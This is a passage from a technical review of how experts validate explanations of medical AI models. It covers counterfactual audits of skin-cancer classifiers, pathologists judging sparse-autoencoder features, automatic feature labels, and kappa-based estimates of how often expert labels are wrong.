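The kappas that DeGrave and colleagues published measure whether each classifier judges malignancy as a dermatologist would, not how reliable the dermatologists' labels are. They compare each dermatologist with each classifier on which image in a pair looks more malignant. Agreement was best for Scanoma and worse than chance for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. The labels can still be correct when kappa is negative. If ModelDerm treats darker lesions as more benign, a dermatologist can correctly report that a lesion is darker, find it more suspicious for that reason, and disagree with ModelDerm.

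### Checking a label by changing the colour

If "pinker" is a correct label, making ordinary images pinker should move a classifier's predictions in the direction the dermatologists reported. DeGrave and colleagues tested this on all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their ISIC set. They converted each image to a colour space that separates colour from lightness, shifted the colour by a fixed amount towards different hues, and measured the average change in each classifier's score for each hue.

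The results matched the labels. For example, DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. DeGrave later shifted colour in two other ways and reached the same conclusions.

The colour test is strong evidence because its result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Unlike Zafeiriou and colleagues' removal of named features, it also tests whether the name is accurate, because the researchers made the change that the name describes.

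The test results matched the dermatologists' labels in the direction of the effect but not in its size. The dermatologists reported a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's score changed the most, dropping by an average of 0.17. How often experts name an attribute is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model responds to it. The researchers changed the colour of the whole image, including the lesion, so the test supports "pinker image" better than "pinker background skin". They interpret the label as a change in lighting or colour balance.

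Most labels never had such a test:

| Label | Effect that the dermatologists' answers suggest | Test by editing images |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker background skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | Colour shift matched the labels |
| Darker background skin | Malignant, in clinical photographs | Brightness shift gave inconsistent results |
| Darker lesion | Usually malignant | None |
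| Atypical pigment networks | Malignant, for three classifiers | None |
| Hair on background skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | None |
| Texture of background skin | Benign, for two classifiers | None |

DeGrave changed the brightness of clinical photographs in three ways to try to separate the effects of lighting and skin tone, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method. For most other attributes, no available tool could reliably change one without changing others. Adding an atypical pigment network, for instance, might also darken the lesion. So even the most common label, a darker lesion, depends on the dermatologists' descriptions and on the generator having changed only what matters to the classifier.

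Newer image editors may make more of these tests possible, though researchers would still have to check that an edit changed nothing else.

### What experts can't name

DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists enter any attribute they "noticed and could describe", and acknowledge that this may leave out patterns that only a model picks up. Other researchers have trained models to predict a person's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists find difficult, and attempts to explain how the models do it in human terms have only partly succeeded. A skin classifier could rely on an equally obscure pattern. The generator would then change that pattern in every pair of images, but the dermatologists might report only the darker pigmentation that appeared with it.

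DeGrave suggests that experts' backgrounds also influence what they report. A dermoscopy specialist, for example, may focus on the patterns taught in dermoscopy courses.

Networks similar to the generator are poor at making large changes of shape, so a classifier could rely on the size of a lesion without the image pairs showing it. The audit may also have missed cases where a classifier responds to something that looks like an artefact, because the dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts.

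### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In most recent studies that show clinicians counterfactual images, the clinicians judge whether the images are realistic, not what changed. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, asked six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to pick the generated retinal photograph out of three. The ten participants were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether images showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, and were right for 81% of real images and 78% of counterfactual ones. They could evidently recognise the disease in generated images, but nobody asked them to name the differences between two versions of an image.

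In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists also rated how realistic images looked, and often gave middling scores even to real mammograms. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find counterfactual images useful for auditing.

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) measures agreement on what generated images show. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real tissue images and images generated to show what a model associates with each class. The images weren't counterfactual pairs. The researchers treat agreement as a measure of how consistently the images are interpreted, not as validation of the model.

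*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the dermatology audit. Pathologists viewed short sequences in which a tissue image gradually changed until a classifier switched its prediction. Three board-certified pathologists, joined by a trainee for one of the three classifiers, used a fixed checklist to mark the features they saw in the first and last images. The researchers chart the average kappa between pairs of raters for each feature, a measure of agreement that the dermatology audit did not calculate.

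Their results on which features changed are less strict, because they count a feature as present if at least one rater ticked it. If three raters each independently tick a feature by mistake in 10% of images, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of images. Such mistakes should affect the first and last images about equally, so a large difference between them is still informative.

A checklist makes kappa easy to calculate but misses any change it doesn't list. For a classifier of two breast cancer types, two raters instead summarised the changes in their own words. In one direction, each reported darker nuclei in five of the eight examples and abnormal-looking cells in four. It isn't clear whether they meant the same examples, so these figures could hide the same kind of disagreement as the dermatologists' totals.

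Žigutytė and colleagues also checked the role of colour without relying on opinion. Their classifier for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair in a tumour, often produced counterfactual images with visibly different staining. From each original image and its counterfactual, they made two hybrids, one with the original tissue structure and the new staining, and one with the new structure and the original staining. They then calculated how much of the change in the classifier's score came from staining and how much from structure.

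Suppose the new staining alone raises the score by 1, the new structure alone raises it by 7, and both together raise it by 9. The extra 1 comes from the combination, so each gets half of it, giving 1.5 for staining and 7.5 for structure. In the actual test, the median change towards instability was 8.9, with medians of 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for staining. The split is approximate because the method for transferring stains isn't perfect. It suggests the pathologists were right to look mainly at tissue structure, but it can't confirm which of the structures they ticked mattered.

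## Pathologists judging sparse features in tissue-image models

Hossain, Bell and colleagues showed two pathologists a panel of tissue patches for each SAE feature and asked them to judge whether the feature was monosemantic, whereas the dermatologists in DeGrave's audit described what made whole classifiers change their predictions. Hossain, Bell and colleagues presented the study and the open-source tool it tests, both called *Histoscope*, at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

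The features come from UNI, a foundation model for tissue images, applied to patches of bowel tissue. UNI turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. The researchers' SAE, released under the account name mnhcorp as *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, expands these into 49,152 features and keeps the 250 most active, while Kim and colleagues' SAE keeps only 30. Keeping more features active may make them harder to interpret, since sparser SAEs tended to have more monosemantic features when Wesp and colleagues compared settings.

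Every patch belongs to a diagnostic class, and the tool also measures how selective each feature is for each class. It ranks the patches from highest to lowest feature activation. At each point in the ranking, it calculates precision (the share of patches so far that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's patches found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 if every patch from the class ranks above all the others.

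The pathologists and the tool gave these verdicts:

| | Pathologists: monosemantic | Pathologists: not monosemantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: monosemantic | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Tool: polysemantic (several meanings) | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Total | 82 | 6 | 88 |

The tool and the pathologists agree on 56 of the 88 features, or 64%. The tool classifies 57% of the features as monosemantic and the pathologists classify 93% that way, so they would agree on 56% by chance (0.57 × 0.93 + 0.43 × 0.07 = 0.56). Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.18, which is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

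However, kappa was as high as these totals allowed. The tool rejected 38 features and the pathologists rejected six, so at least 32 verdicts had to differ. All six were among the tool's 38, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time if the pathologists had rejected six features at random. The pathologists and the tool therefore seem to rank the features' clarity somewhat similarly and to differ mainly in how strict they are.

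### Was the tool too strict or were the pathologists too generous?

Hossain and colleagues think the tool's definition was too narrow. They report that most of the 32 disputed features responded to a tissue pattern that occurs in several diagnostic classes. Suppose a feature responds to lymphocytes, and half the patches full of lymphocytes belong to the class "inflammation" and half to "tumour". Precision for either class then stays near 0.5 as the tool works down its list, so the feature looks polysemantic. A pathologist who sees a panel full of lymphocytes will reasonably say that the feature has one meaning.

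Alternatively, pathologists may be able to find a common theme in almost any panel. Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for real units, because the model placed similar sentences near each other. UNI probably places similar patches near each other too. Bowel tissue also has a limited range of structures, so the patches in most panels will share something, such as glands.

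The 50 features that both the tool and the pathologists accepted don't help decide between these explanations. The tool chose them because they respond mainly to one diagnostic class. If most patches in a panel show the same diagnosis, a pathologist can always take that diagnosis as the shared meaning.

Control panels could settle the question, provided the pathologists don't know which panels they are. Several kinds would be useful:

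- **Random patches** would show how often pathologists find a theme when the patches share nothing except that they come from the bowel.
- **Mixed panels**, with half the patches from one feature and half from an unrelated one, would show how often pathologists miss a second meaning.
- **Random patches from one diagnostic class** would show whether a shared diagnosis is enough for a panel to pass.
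- **Top patches for a random direction** would show whether the SAE's features are any clearer than arbitrary directions in UNI.

The results would allow a correction. Suppose pathologists accept every panel that truly has one meaning and a share f of those that don't. If a share m of the 38 disputed and rejected features have one meaning, pathologists will accept a share m + (1 − m) × f of them. They accepted 32 of the 38, so m = (32/38 − f) / (1 − f).

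| Panels without one meaning that pathologists accept (f) | Features among the 38 that truly have one meaning (m) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 14% | 82% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 21% |

Bolukbasi's annotators both found a pattern in 14% of random draws. If pathologists were equally cautious, the correction would hardly matter, but if they accepted 80% of mixed panels, most of the 38 features would have several meanings, which would match the tool's output.

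*Histoscope* may already contain relevant evidence. The pathologists judged 82% of all panels monosemantic, and the table above has 82 such features. This suggests there were 100 panels and the pathologists accepted none of the other 12. If those 12 were mixed controls, f is probably below 22% (the upper 95% confidence limit), and the tool was too strict. If they were ordinary features, their rejection shows that the pathologists were willing to reject panels, but not how often they wrongly accepted one.

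The 82% figure also doesn't measure how often the two pathologists agreed with each other. If each had independently accepted 82% of panels at random, they would still have agreed on about 70% of them (0.82² + 0.18²). The 100 features are only 0.2% of the SAE's 49,152, so the result applies to the rest only if the researchers chose the 100 at random.

As a control for their automated organ-overlap score, Wesp and colleagues also calculated it for 100 random sets of ten images. They counted a feature as better than chance if it scored above the average for the random sets. This test is lenient, because roughly half of the random sets would also pass it. A stricter rule could require a feature to score higher than 95 of the 100.

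Wesp and colleagues' other control was an image model with random weights. Its SAEs scored 0.038 to 0.202 for monosemanticity, depending on their settings, compared with 0.036 to 0.394 for SAEs of the trained model. The trained model's best SAEs were clearly better, but its worst scored no higher than the untrained model's. Panels from an untrained model would also be a demanding control for pathologists, because any theme they found could not reflect anything the model had learned about tissue.

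### Agreement on generated images

Experts who agree that a feature has one meaning still have to name it, sometimes from generated images. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues measured how much using generated images affects agreement. Four pathologists assigned classes to real patches and to two kinds of image generated from classifiers built on UNI.

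A class visualisation starts as random noise, which a program adjusts over 8,192 steps to raise the classifier's score for one class, such as fat. The resulting image shows what the classifier responds to most strongly for that class. An activation atlas covers the model's internal activity more broadly. To make one, the researchers recorded the activity of a middle layer on all the training patches, placed patches with similar activity near each other on a map, and divided the map into a grid. For each square, they averaged the activity and generated an image that produced roughly that average.

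When pathologists sorted images into nine classes of bowel tissue, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75 for real patches, 0.58 for atlas images and 0.31 for class visualisations. If they used all nine classes equally often, two pathologists would agree on about 78% of the real patches, 63% of the atlas images and 39% of the class visualisations. In the class visualisations, they could still recognise fat, lymphocytes, normal lining and tumour fairly well, but had more trouble telling smooth muscle from the connective tissue around a tumour, since both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

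Gustav and colleagues attribute ambiguity in the atlases to the complexity of the tissue rather than to the method of generating images. Tissue complexity can't explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31, because the nine classes were the same. The classifier also identified 92% of real patches correctly, so it could tell the tissues apart. Either the class visualisations lose some of the information the classifier uses, or the classifier relies partly on patterns that pathologists don't recognise.

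The researchers also made atlases from images of several cancers. They calculated agreement twice, first with all adenocarcinomas (cancers that form glands) combined into one class, then with each type separate.

| Cancer types in the atlas | Kappa with adenocarcinomas combined | Kappa with every type separate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The article's abstract contrasts a kappa of 0.82 with one of 0.11, but both the number of cancers and the fineness of the classes differ between the two. Finer classes alone lowered kappa by 0.23 in one atlas and 0.26 in the other, and adding cancers lowered it by more.

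In the smaller atlas, the only adenocarcinomas were of the colon and rectum, which look very similar under a microscope, so a pathologist may have been unable to tell them apart from the image. With eight cancer types, kappa was 0.30 even with adenocarcinomas combined into one answer, lower than with eleven types. At least half of the eight types are adenocarcinomas, so adenocarcinoma was probably a very common answer, which lowers kappa.

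These values probably understate agreement on the generated patches that Kim and colleagues showed their pathologists, because the image generator had learned to produce realistic tissue and the pathologists could watch a pattern grow stronger across a series. But the pathologists confirmed that the features were recognisable while working closely with the researchers, and that is weaker evidence than a blinded test with controls.

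At least one of Kim and colleagues' labels supports a claim about cancer itself. They examined a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects which drugs a lung cancer patient should get. One of the model's two most influential features was labelled "hobnailing", a pattern in which cells bulge from a surface like the heads of nails. Kim and colleagues propose hobnailing as a new sign of EGFR mutations, though this still has to be confirmed in other patients. If another pathologist would have called the pattern something else, researchers trying to confirm the link could look for the wrong thing.

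Outside medicine, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares free-text descriptions of features without asking a person which ones match. Four people and two AI models described generated images for 100 randomly chosen SAE features and scored how clear each set of images was. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers with CLIP, a model that gives similar texts similar lists, and measured how spread out the lists were. A small spread suggests agreement, but raters who all wrote something vague, such as "tissue", would also produce a small spread.

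### Labels that models write

Hossain and colleagues note that few studies test SAE features of tissue models against expert judgment. Much of the recent work on medical images uses automatic labels instead. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label 16,299 of the 16,384 features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. That is about 160 times as many features as *Histoscope*'s pathologists seem to have judged.

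The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted it could interpret X-rays reliably. For each feature, they gave it 25 examples that strongly activated the feature and 25 that didn't activate it. If a feature responded to something visible in the X-ray that the text didn't mention, such as a tilted image, GPT-4o could only guess from words that happened to appear alongside it.

A language model then used each label to predict whether the feature was active on up to 200 other examples. Only 288 labels (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level that Bouzid and colleagues give for random guessing. However, a label vague enough to fit every report could score well above 0.5. If half the examples activate the feature, a model that always answers "active" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

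Many labels were vague. GPT-4o labelled 17 features "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which describes a routine part of radiology reporting. The low scores may reflect GPT-4o's limits as well as unclear features, and a current model would probably write better labels.

Specific labels can also mislead someone who uses them. Wesp and colleagues used their MedGemma labels to search for scans by text, with a query for CT images of an elderly patient's abdomen. With one image model, the search picked features whose labels mixed CT and MRI and returned chest images, while with the other it returned abdominal CT images. This was a single query, and the scans showed only normal anatomy, so the labels have not been tested on disease.

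Researchers can check some labels without relying on expert opinion. *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* reports that individual features correlate strongly with counts of particular cells, such as lymphocytes. Such a correlation supports the label "lymphocytes" but doesn't prove it. The imagined feature for crowded dark nuclei would also correlate with lymphocyte counts, because lymphocytes are the most common cells with such nuclei in many tissues.

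Kim and colleagues tested feature labels by using them to correct a tumour classifier. They trained the classifier on slides where tissue folds appeared with normal samples, then tested it on slides where they appeared with tumours. It detected 61% of the tumours. When they switched off the features labelled as tissue folds, without retraining the classifier, it detected 95%. This is good evidence that those labels were accurate enough to be useful, although folds are much easier to recognise than most tissue patterns.

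Experts' time is too expensive for researchers to have them label every feature, but researchers also rarely ask them to check a sample, which would take far less time. At two minutes per label, a radiologist could review a random sample of 200 MAIRA-2 labels in less than seven hours.

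## Medical experts predicting when a text feature will be active

Bouzid and colleagues had a language model use each label to predict when its feature would be active. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) gave the same test to five medical experts who work with Doctolib, the French health technology company that employs both researchers.

The features come from a system that searches for medical passages relevant to a question. A text model turns each passage or question into 1,024 numbers, and an SAE expands these into 3,072 features and keeps the 64 most active. To label a feature, the researchers gave the language model MedGemma the five passages and five questions that activated it most, and two passages that didn't activate it. MedGemma wrote a short topic, a one- or two-sentence description and some keywords. For feature 2177, the topic was "bone", and the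 description mentioned bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and cells.

The five experts worked separately on 30 features. For each feature, they read its description and a passage, then rated whether the feature would be active on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). The feature was among the 20 most active on 15 of the passages and inactive on the other 15. The experts' average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with actual activation and gave the right answer for 27 of the 30 passages. In all three errors, the experts expected an active feature to be inactive.

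This tests validity because the experts' predictions are scored against recorded activations rather than anyone's opinion. The patch test of the colon cancer feature had the same advantage, but its participants had studied 100 examples and could succeed without being able to say what they had learned. The Doctolib experts had only a written description of the feature, so their score measures how much the description conveys.

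### What 27 out of 30 can show

The experts recognised 12 of the 15 active passages and raised no false alarms on the 15 inactive ones. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. Even if their long-run false alarm rate were 10%, they would have about a one in five chance of raising no false alarms on 15 inactive passages.

Even a low false-alarm rate would matter outside the test, where active passages are much rarer. An average feature is active on about 2% of texts, since only 64 of the 3,072 features are active at a time. Suppose experts recognise 80% of active passages and wrongly label 5% of inactive ones as active. In 1,000 ordinary passages, they would correctly identify 17 of the 21 active ones and wrongly label 49 others as active, so about three-quarters of their "active" answers would be wrong.

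The features were also unusually easy to describe. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 that scored best in an automated version of the test, in which MedGemma made the predictions. Those 60 are the top 2.5% of the 2,379 features with a score. Another 693 had no score, mostly because they were active on too few texts. Across all 2,379, the correlation between MedGemma's predictions and actual activation averaged 0.44. The experts' 0.81 doesn't show that they are better than MedGemma, because they saw only features from the top 60 and the researchers calculated the two correlations differently.

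MedGemma wrote the descriptions, so the test doesn't measure how good an expert's own labels would be. It also used only one passage per feature, so a description that covers half of a feature's activity could pass or fail by chance. The 90% therefore applies to the set of descriptions, not to any single one.

Averaging five people's ratings hides how well each of them did. The paper gives no individual scores and no measure of agreement between the experts, but it is possible to work out a plausible range. If all five are equally accurate, and c is the correlation between any two experts' ratings, then:

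one expert's correlation with activation = 0.81 × √((1 + 4c) / 5)

If the experts always gave identical ratings, c would be 1, and each would score 0.81 alone. If their mistakes were independent, their ratings would be correlated only because each is correlated with the truth, so c would be the square of one expert's correlation. The equation then gives c = 0.28 and a correlation of 0.53 for one expert. Real experts share some mistakes, so a project with only one expert would probably get a correlation between 0.53 and 0.81, below the published 0.81.

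The test also left out weak activation. A passage counted as active only if the feature was among its 20 strongest, although 64 features are active on each text. In the automated test, MedGemma's average estimate of the probability that a feature was active fell from 46% when the feature was among the five strongest to 13% when it ranked 46th to 64th. For inactive features, the average was 6%. The descriptions are therefore little help in predicting a feature's weaker activity, as one would expect of labels written from top-activating examples.

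Medical knowledge can lead an expert to the wrong prediction. One passage in the collection recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months for children taking a retinoid drug. A doctor would reasonably expect the features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" to be active on it, but both are inactive. The passage describes laboratory monitoring without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". Many of these features may respond to specific words more than to medical content. In the automated test, a list of distinctive words predicted activation as well as MedGemma's descriptions did.

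### Rating labels instead of using them

In most studies, experts judge whether a label looks right, which is quicker than predicting when the feature will be active. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports such a check for a model that uses intensive care records to predict deaths. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 automatic labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no label received a 1.

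The clinicians agreed that the labels were mostly good but not on which ones were less good, with weighted kappas between clinicians of only 0.11 to 0.47. Their ratings differed by just 0.77 points on average, and kappa is lower when ratings vary little. Closer agreement would still have been weak evidence that the labels were valid, because the clinicians saw the same examples as the language model that wrote them.

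The clinicians' objections are more informative than the average scores. Six labels received a 2 from at least one clinician. Some of these labels named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (in which the heart can't pump enough blood), even though the measurements behind the feature couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock. A broader label, such as "shock", would have been more accurate.

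For general language models, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured agreement between two researchers experienced in interpreting SAEs. An AI agent had described what activates each feature of the model Gemma 2, which words become more likely when it is artificially strengthened, and how the two are connected. The two researchers separately judged 40 features without seeing the agent's scores.

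| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the connection, from 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic weights) |
| Plausibility, reduced to pass or fail | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Type of connection: same concept, related concept or no clear link | 70% | 0.576 |

The first and last kappas aren't directly comparable, because quadratic weights penalize small differences only lightly. But the unweighted kappa for pass or fail is also well above 0.576, so the researchers seem to have found it easier to judge whether an explanation was plausible than to identify the kind of connection it described. They disagreed on the type for 12 of the 40 features.

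Raters agree more easily when some explanations are clearly bad. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middling and high scores, while the intensive care clinicians rated a set in which nearly everything looked acceptable. The comparison therefore doesn't show that interpretability researchers are more reliable than the clinicians.

Among 215 features whose descriptions of input and output both passed automated checks, 70.7% had an effect on the output that didn't match what activated them. One feature is active on text about tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu more likely. Another is active on the word "progress" and makes British forms such as "whilst" more likely. The exact percentage is uncertain because it depends on the judgment that the two researchers found hardest. Still, an auditor who relies on a label based only on top-activating examples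 may correctly understand when a feature is active without learning how it affects the model's output.

Huang and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that explanations with high scores don't necessarily predict what happens when researchers intervene on a model, according to McCann (2026) in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

### Accurate labels that fit many features

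A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. McCann reanalysed 722 hand-labelled features from two language models. The experts in the field who labelled them used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂(722) = 9.5 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates. On average, a label supplied 6.65 bits and left 2.85, which is about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven features (2^2.85 = 7.2).

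These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a single audit. The features come from two models and many layers, so adding the model and layer to each label would separate many of them. The 15 most common labels are all about singular and plural words or "he" and "she", so the collection covers a narrow subject in great detail. But the short labels did leave out things the labellers had noticed. In their notes, the labellers described some of the "plural nouns" features as active mainly in algebra or scientific text.

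A prediction test like Doctolib's can easily miss that a label is too broad. Suppose one feature responds to lymphocytes inside tumours and another to lymphocytes in lymph nodes, and two pathologists agree on the label "lymphocytes" for both. If the test draws its inactive patches at random, few of them will contain lymphocytes, so the label will predict both features' activation well. But an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses the immune response to a tumour couldn't tell from the labels which feature to look at.

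McCann proposes a harder test, called discrimination scoring:

1. Find the features that are most often active on the same inputs as the labelled feature.
2. For each of these similar features, choose pairs of inputs. One input activates only the labelled feature, and the other activates only the similar one.
3. Show a judge the label and ask how likely the labelled feature is to be active on each input.
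4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the right input.

In the example, "lymphocytes" would score about 50%, the same as guessing, while "lymphocytes inside tumour" should score much higher. McCann describes the method but does not test it, so nobody yet knows how expert labels would score. Doctolib's SAE has separate features for "kidney stones" and "kidney disease", which would make a good first test for doctors.

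A label can be too specific, as the clinicians' objection to "cardiogenic shock" shows. Discrimination scoring would help distinguish useful detail from unjustified detail, because a wrong detail would make the judge choose the wrong input more often.

### Labels on unfamiliar inputs

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the collection of text used to find its top examples. More recently, researchers have asked whether a label still holds when the form of the text changes but its meaning stays the same.

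In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Serbian for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other. The test covered 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne selected features of the language model Gemma 3 that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which is good evidence that they respond to meaning. All these features had automatic labels that described content, such as "political leaders". The table shows how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence, in an earlier and a later layer of the model.

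| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, about a third of the features were inactive on the Cyrillic Serbian version. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A reader of the label would have no reason to expect this. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training, and Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of the four.

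The gap between Serbian and the other languages is partly due to how the features were selected, since every feature had already been active on English and Russian versions of the sentence. This doesn't affect the gap between the two alphabets. Karne also recorded activity only at the end of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier and then stopped counts as a miss. Some of the misses may therefore be due more to when the feature was active than to what it means.

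Doctolib's labels show a similar decline on new material. MedGemma wrote them from one collection of medical texts, and its predictions on that collection had an average correlation of 0.44 with activation. On five other collections, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, so the labels still had some predictive value.

Changing the stain or scanner used for a tissue slide is a bit like changing the alphabet of a text, because the structure stays the same but looks different. Labels don't always fail when this happens. For example, the cribriform features that Zafeiriou and colleagues named still worked fairly well at another hospital. But a team that labels features using slides from one hospital can't assume that every feature will still work elsewhere, and more opinions on the same slides wouldn't reveal a failure.

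### When retraining produces different features

Even a perfect label describes a feature of only one SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to match features between the two SAEs. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the model's activity. An algorithm paired every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, once for each kind of direction, so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

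By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features for the small language model Pythia 160M and only 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Labels for features that appeared in only one training run predicted activation less well on average than labels for shared features, but many predicted it very well. For example, one run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other run was unrelated and had a vague label. A high label score therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature.

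In Paulo and Belrose's tests, SAEs that keep a fixed number of the most active features were less stable than an older type that penalises activity. Kim and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, and Bouchacourt and Brison all used the less stable type. Paulo and Belrose tested only language models, so the results could be different for tissue images.

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on more data makes their features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). Only 2% of features closely matched those of the large run after training on 5 million tokens, rising to 29% with 50 million. Even the smallest SAE reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the large one, and automated scores for the labels didn't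 consistently improve with more data, so a team can't use either measure to tell whether its features would reappear.

A less worrying interpretation is that different SAEs may divide similar information differently, much as two pathologists might divide one growth pattern into different subtypes. Ghosh and colleagues cite research suggesting that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and, as a group, cover much the same information in every run. The size of the SAE also affects how that information is divided. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single "mathematics" feature can split into separate features for algebra, geometry and other topics.

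If pathologists label 1,000 features and the team then retrains its SAE, the old feature numbers will no longer identify the features they labelled. If the team matches features by direction and the rates for language models apply, 300 to 420 labels could carry over, and the pathologists would have to label the rest again. Keeping the original SAE avoids this only until the team updates the underlying model, because an SAE trained on the old version may not fit the new one.

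Instability also weakens negative findings. If none of the 1,000 labels mentions tissue folds, the auditor can't conclude that the classifier ignores them, because another training run might have produced a clear feature for folds.

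## What error rate the cases imply for expert feature labels

None of the eight cases measured how often experts' own names for features are wrong, so any estimate must rely on how often experts agree and on the few tests that compared their answers with recorded activity.

| Case | What experts judged | Vocabulary | Training | Experts | Main figure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
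| Breast biopsies (Elmore and colleagues) | Diagnosis | Fixed | Clinical practice | 115 | 75.3% matched the panel | None beyond the panel |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | BI-RADS category after a suggestion | Fixed | Clinical practice | 27 | 20% to 46% correct after a wrong suggestion | Reference categories |
| Retinal photographs (Krause and colleagues) | Disease grade | Fixed | Specialist practice | 3 | Each caught 74% to 82% of moderate or worse disease | None beyond their own consensus |
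| Prostate patterns (GleasonXAI) | Growth patterns | Fixed | Clinical practice, guidelines | 14 groups of 3 | Kappa from 0.77 down to 0.32 as detail increased | None |
| Colon cancer feature (Wulczyn and colleagues) | Whether a patch belongs to a cluster | Fixed | 100 examples, half with answers | 5 | Two pathologists agreed on 93.5% | The algorithm's assignments |
| Skin-cancer classifiers (DeGrave and colleagues) | Differences between two images | Free, then a list | Clinical practice | 2 | No kappa for the labels | Colour test of one label |
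| Tissue features (*Histoscope*) | Whether patches share one meaning | Fixed | Clinical practice | 2 | 82% of panels accepted | None |
| Text features (Bouchacourt and Brison) | Whether a feature is active | Fixed | Clinical practice | 5 | Averaged answers right on 27 of 30 | Recorded activations |

The dermatologists were the only experts who chose their own words, and nobody has published a kappa for those words. The agreement between *Histoscope*'s two pathologists is also unknown, and outsiders can't calculate it because the released files leave out the pathologists' responses.

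### From kappa to an error rate

Suppose two experts say whether each patch contains cribriform glands. Half the patches do, each expert is wrong with the same probability e, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Each expert says "present" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

kappa = (1 − 2e + 2e² − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 − 4e + 4e² = (1 − 2e)²

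Solving for the error rate gives:

e = (1 − √kappa) / 2

Kappa falls quickly as errors increase because a mistake by either expert causes a disagreement. A 5% error rate lowers it to 0.81.

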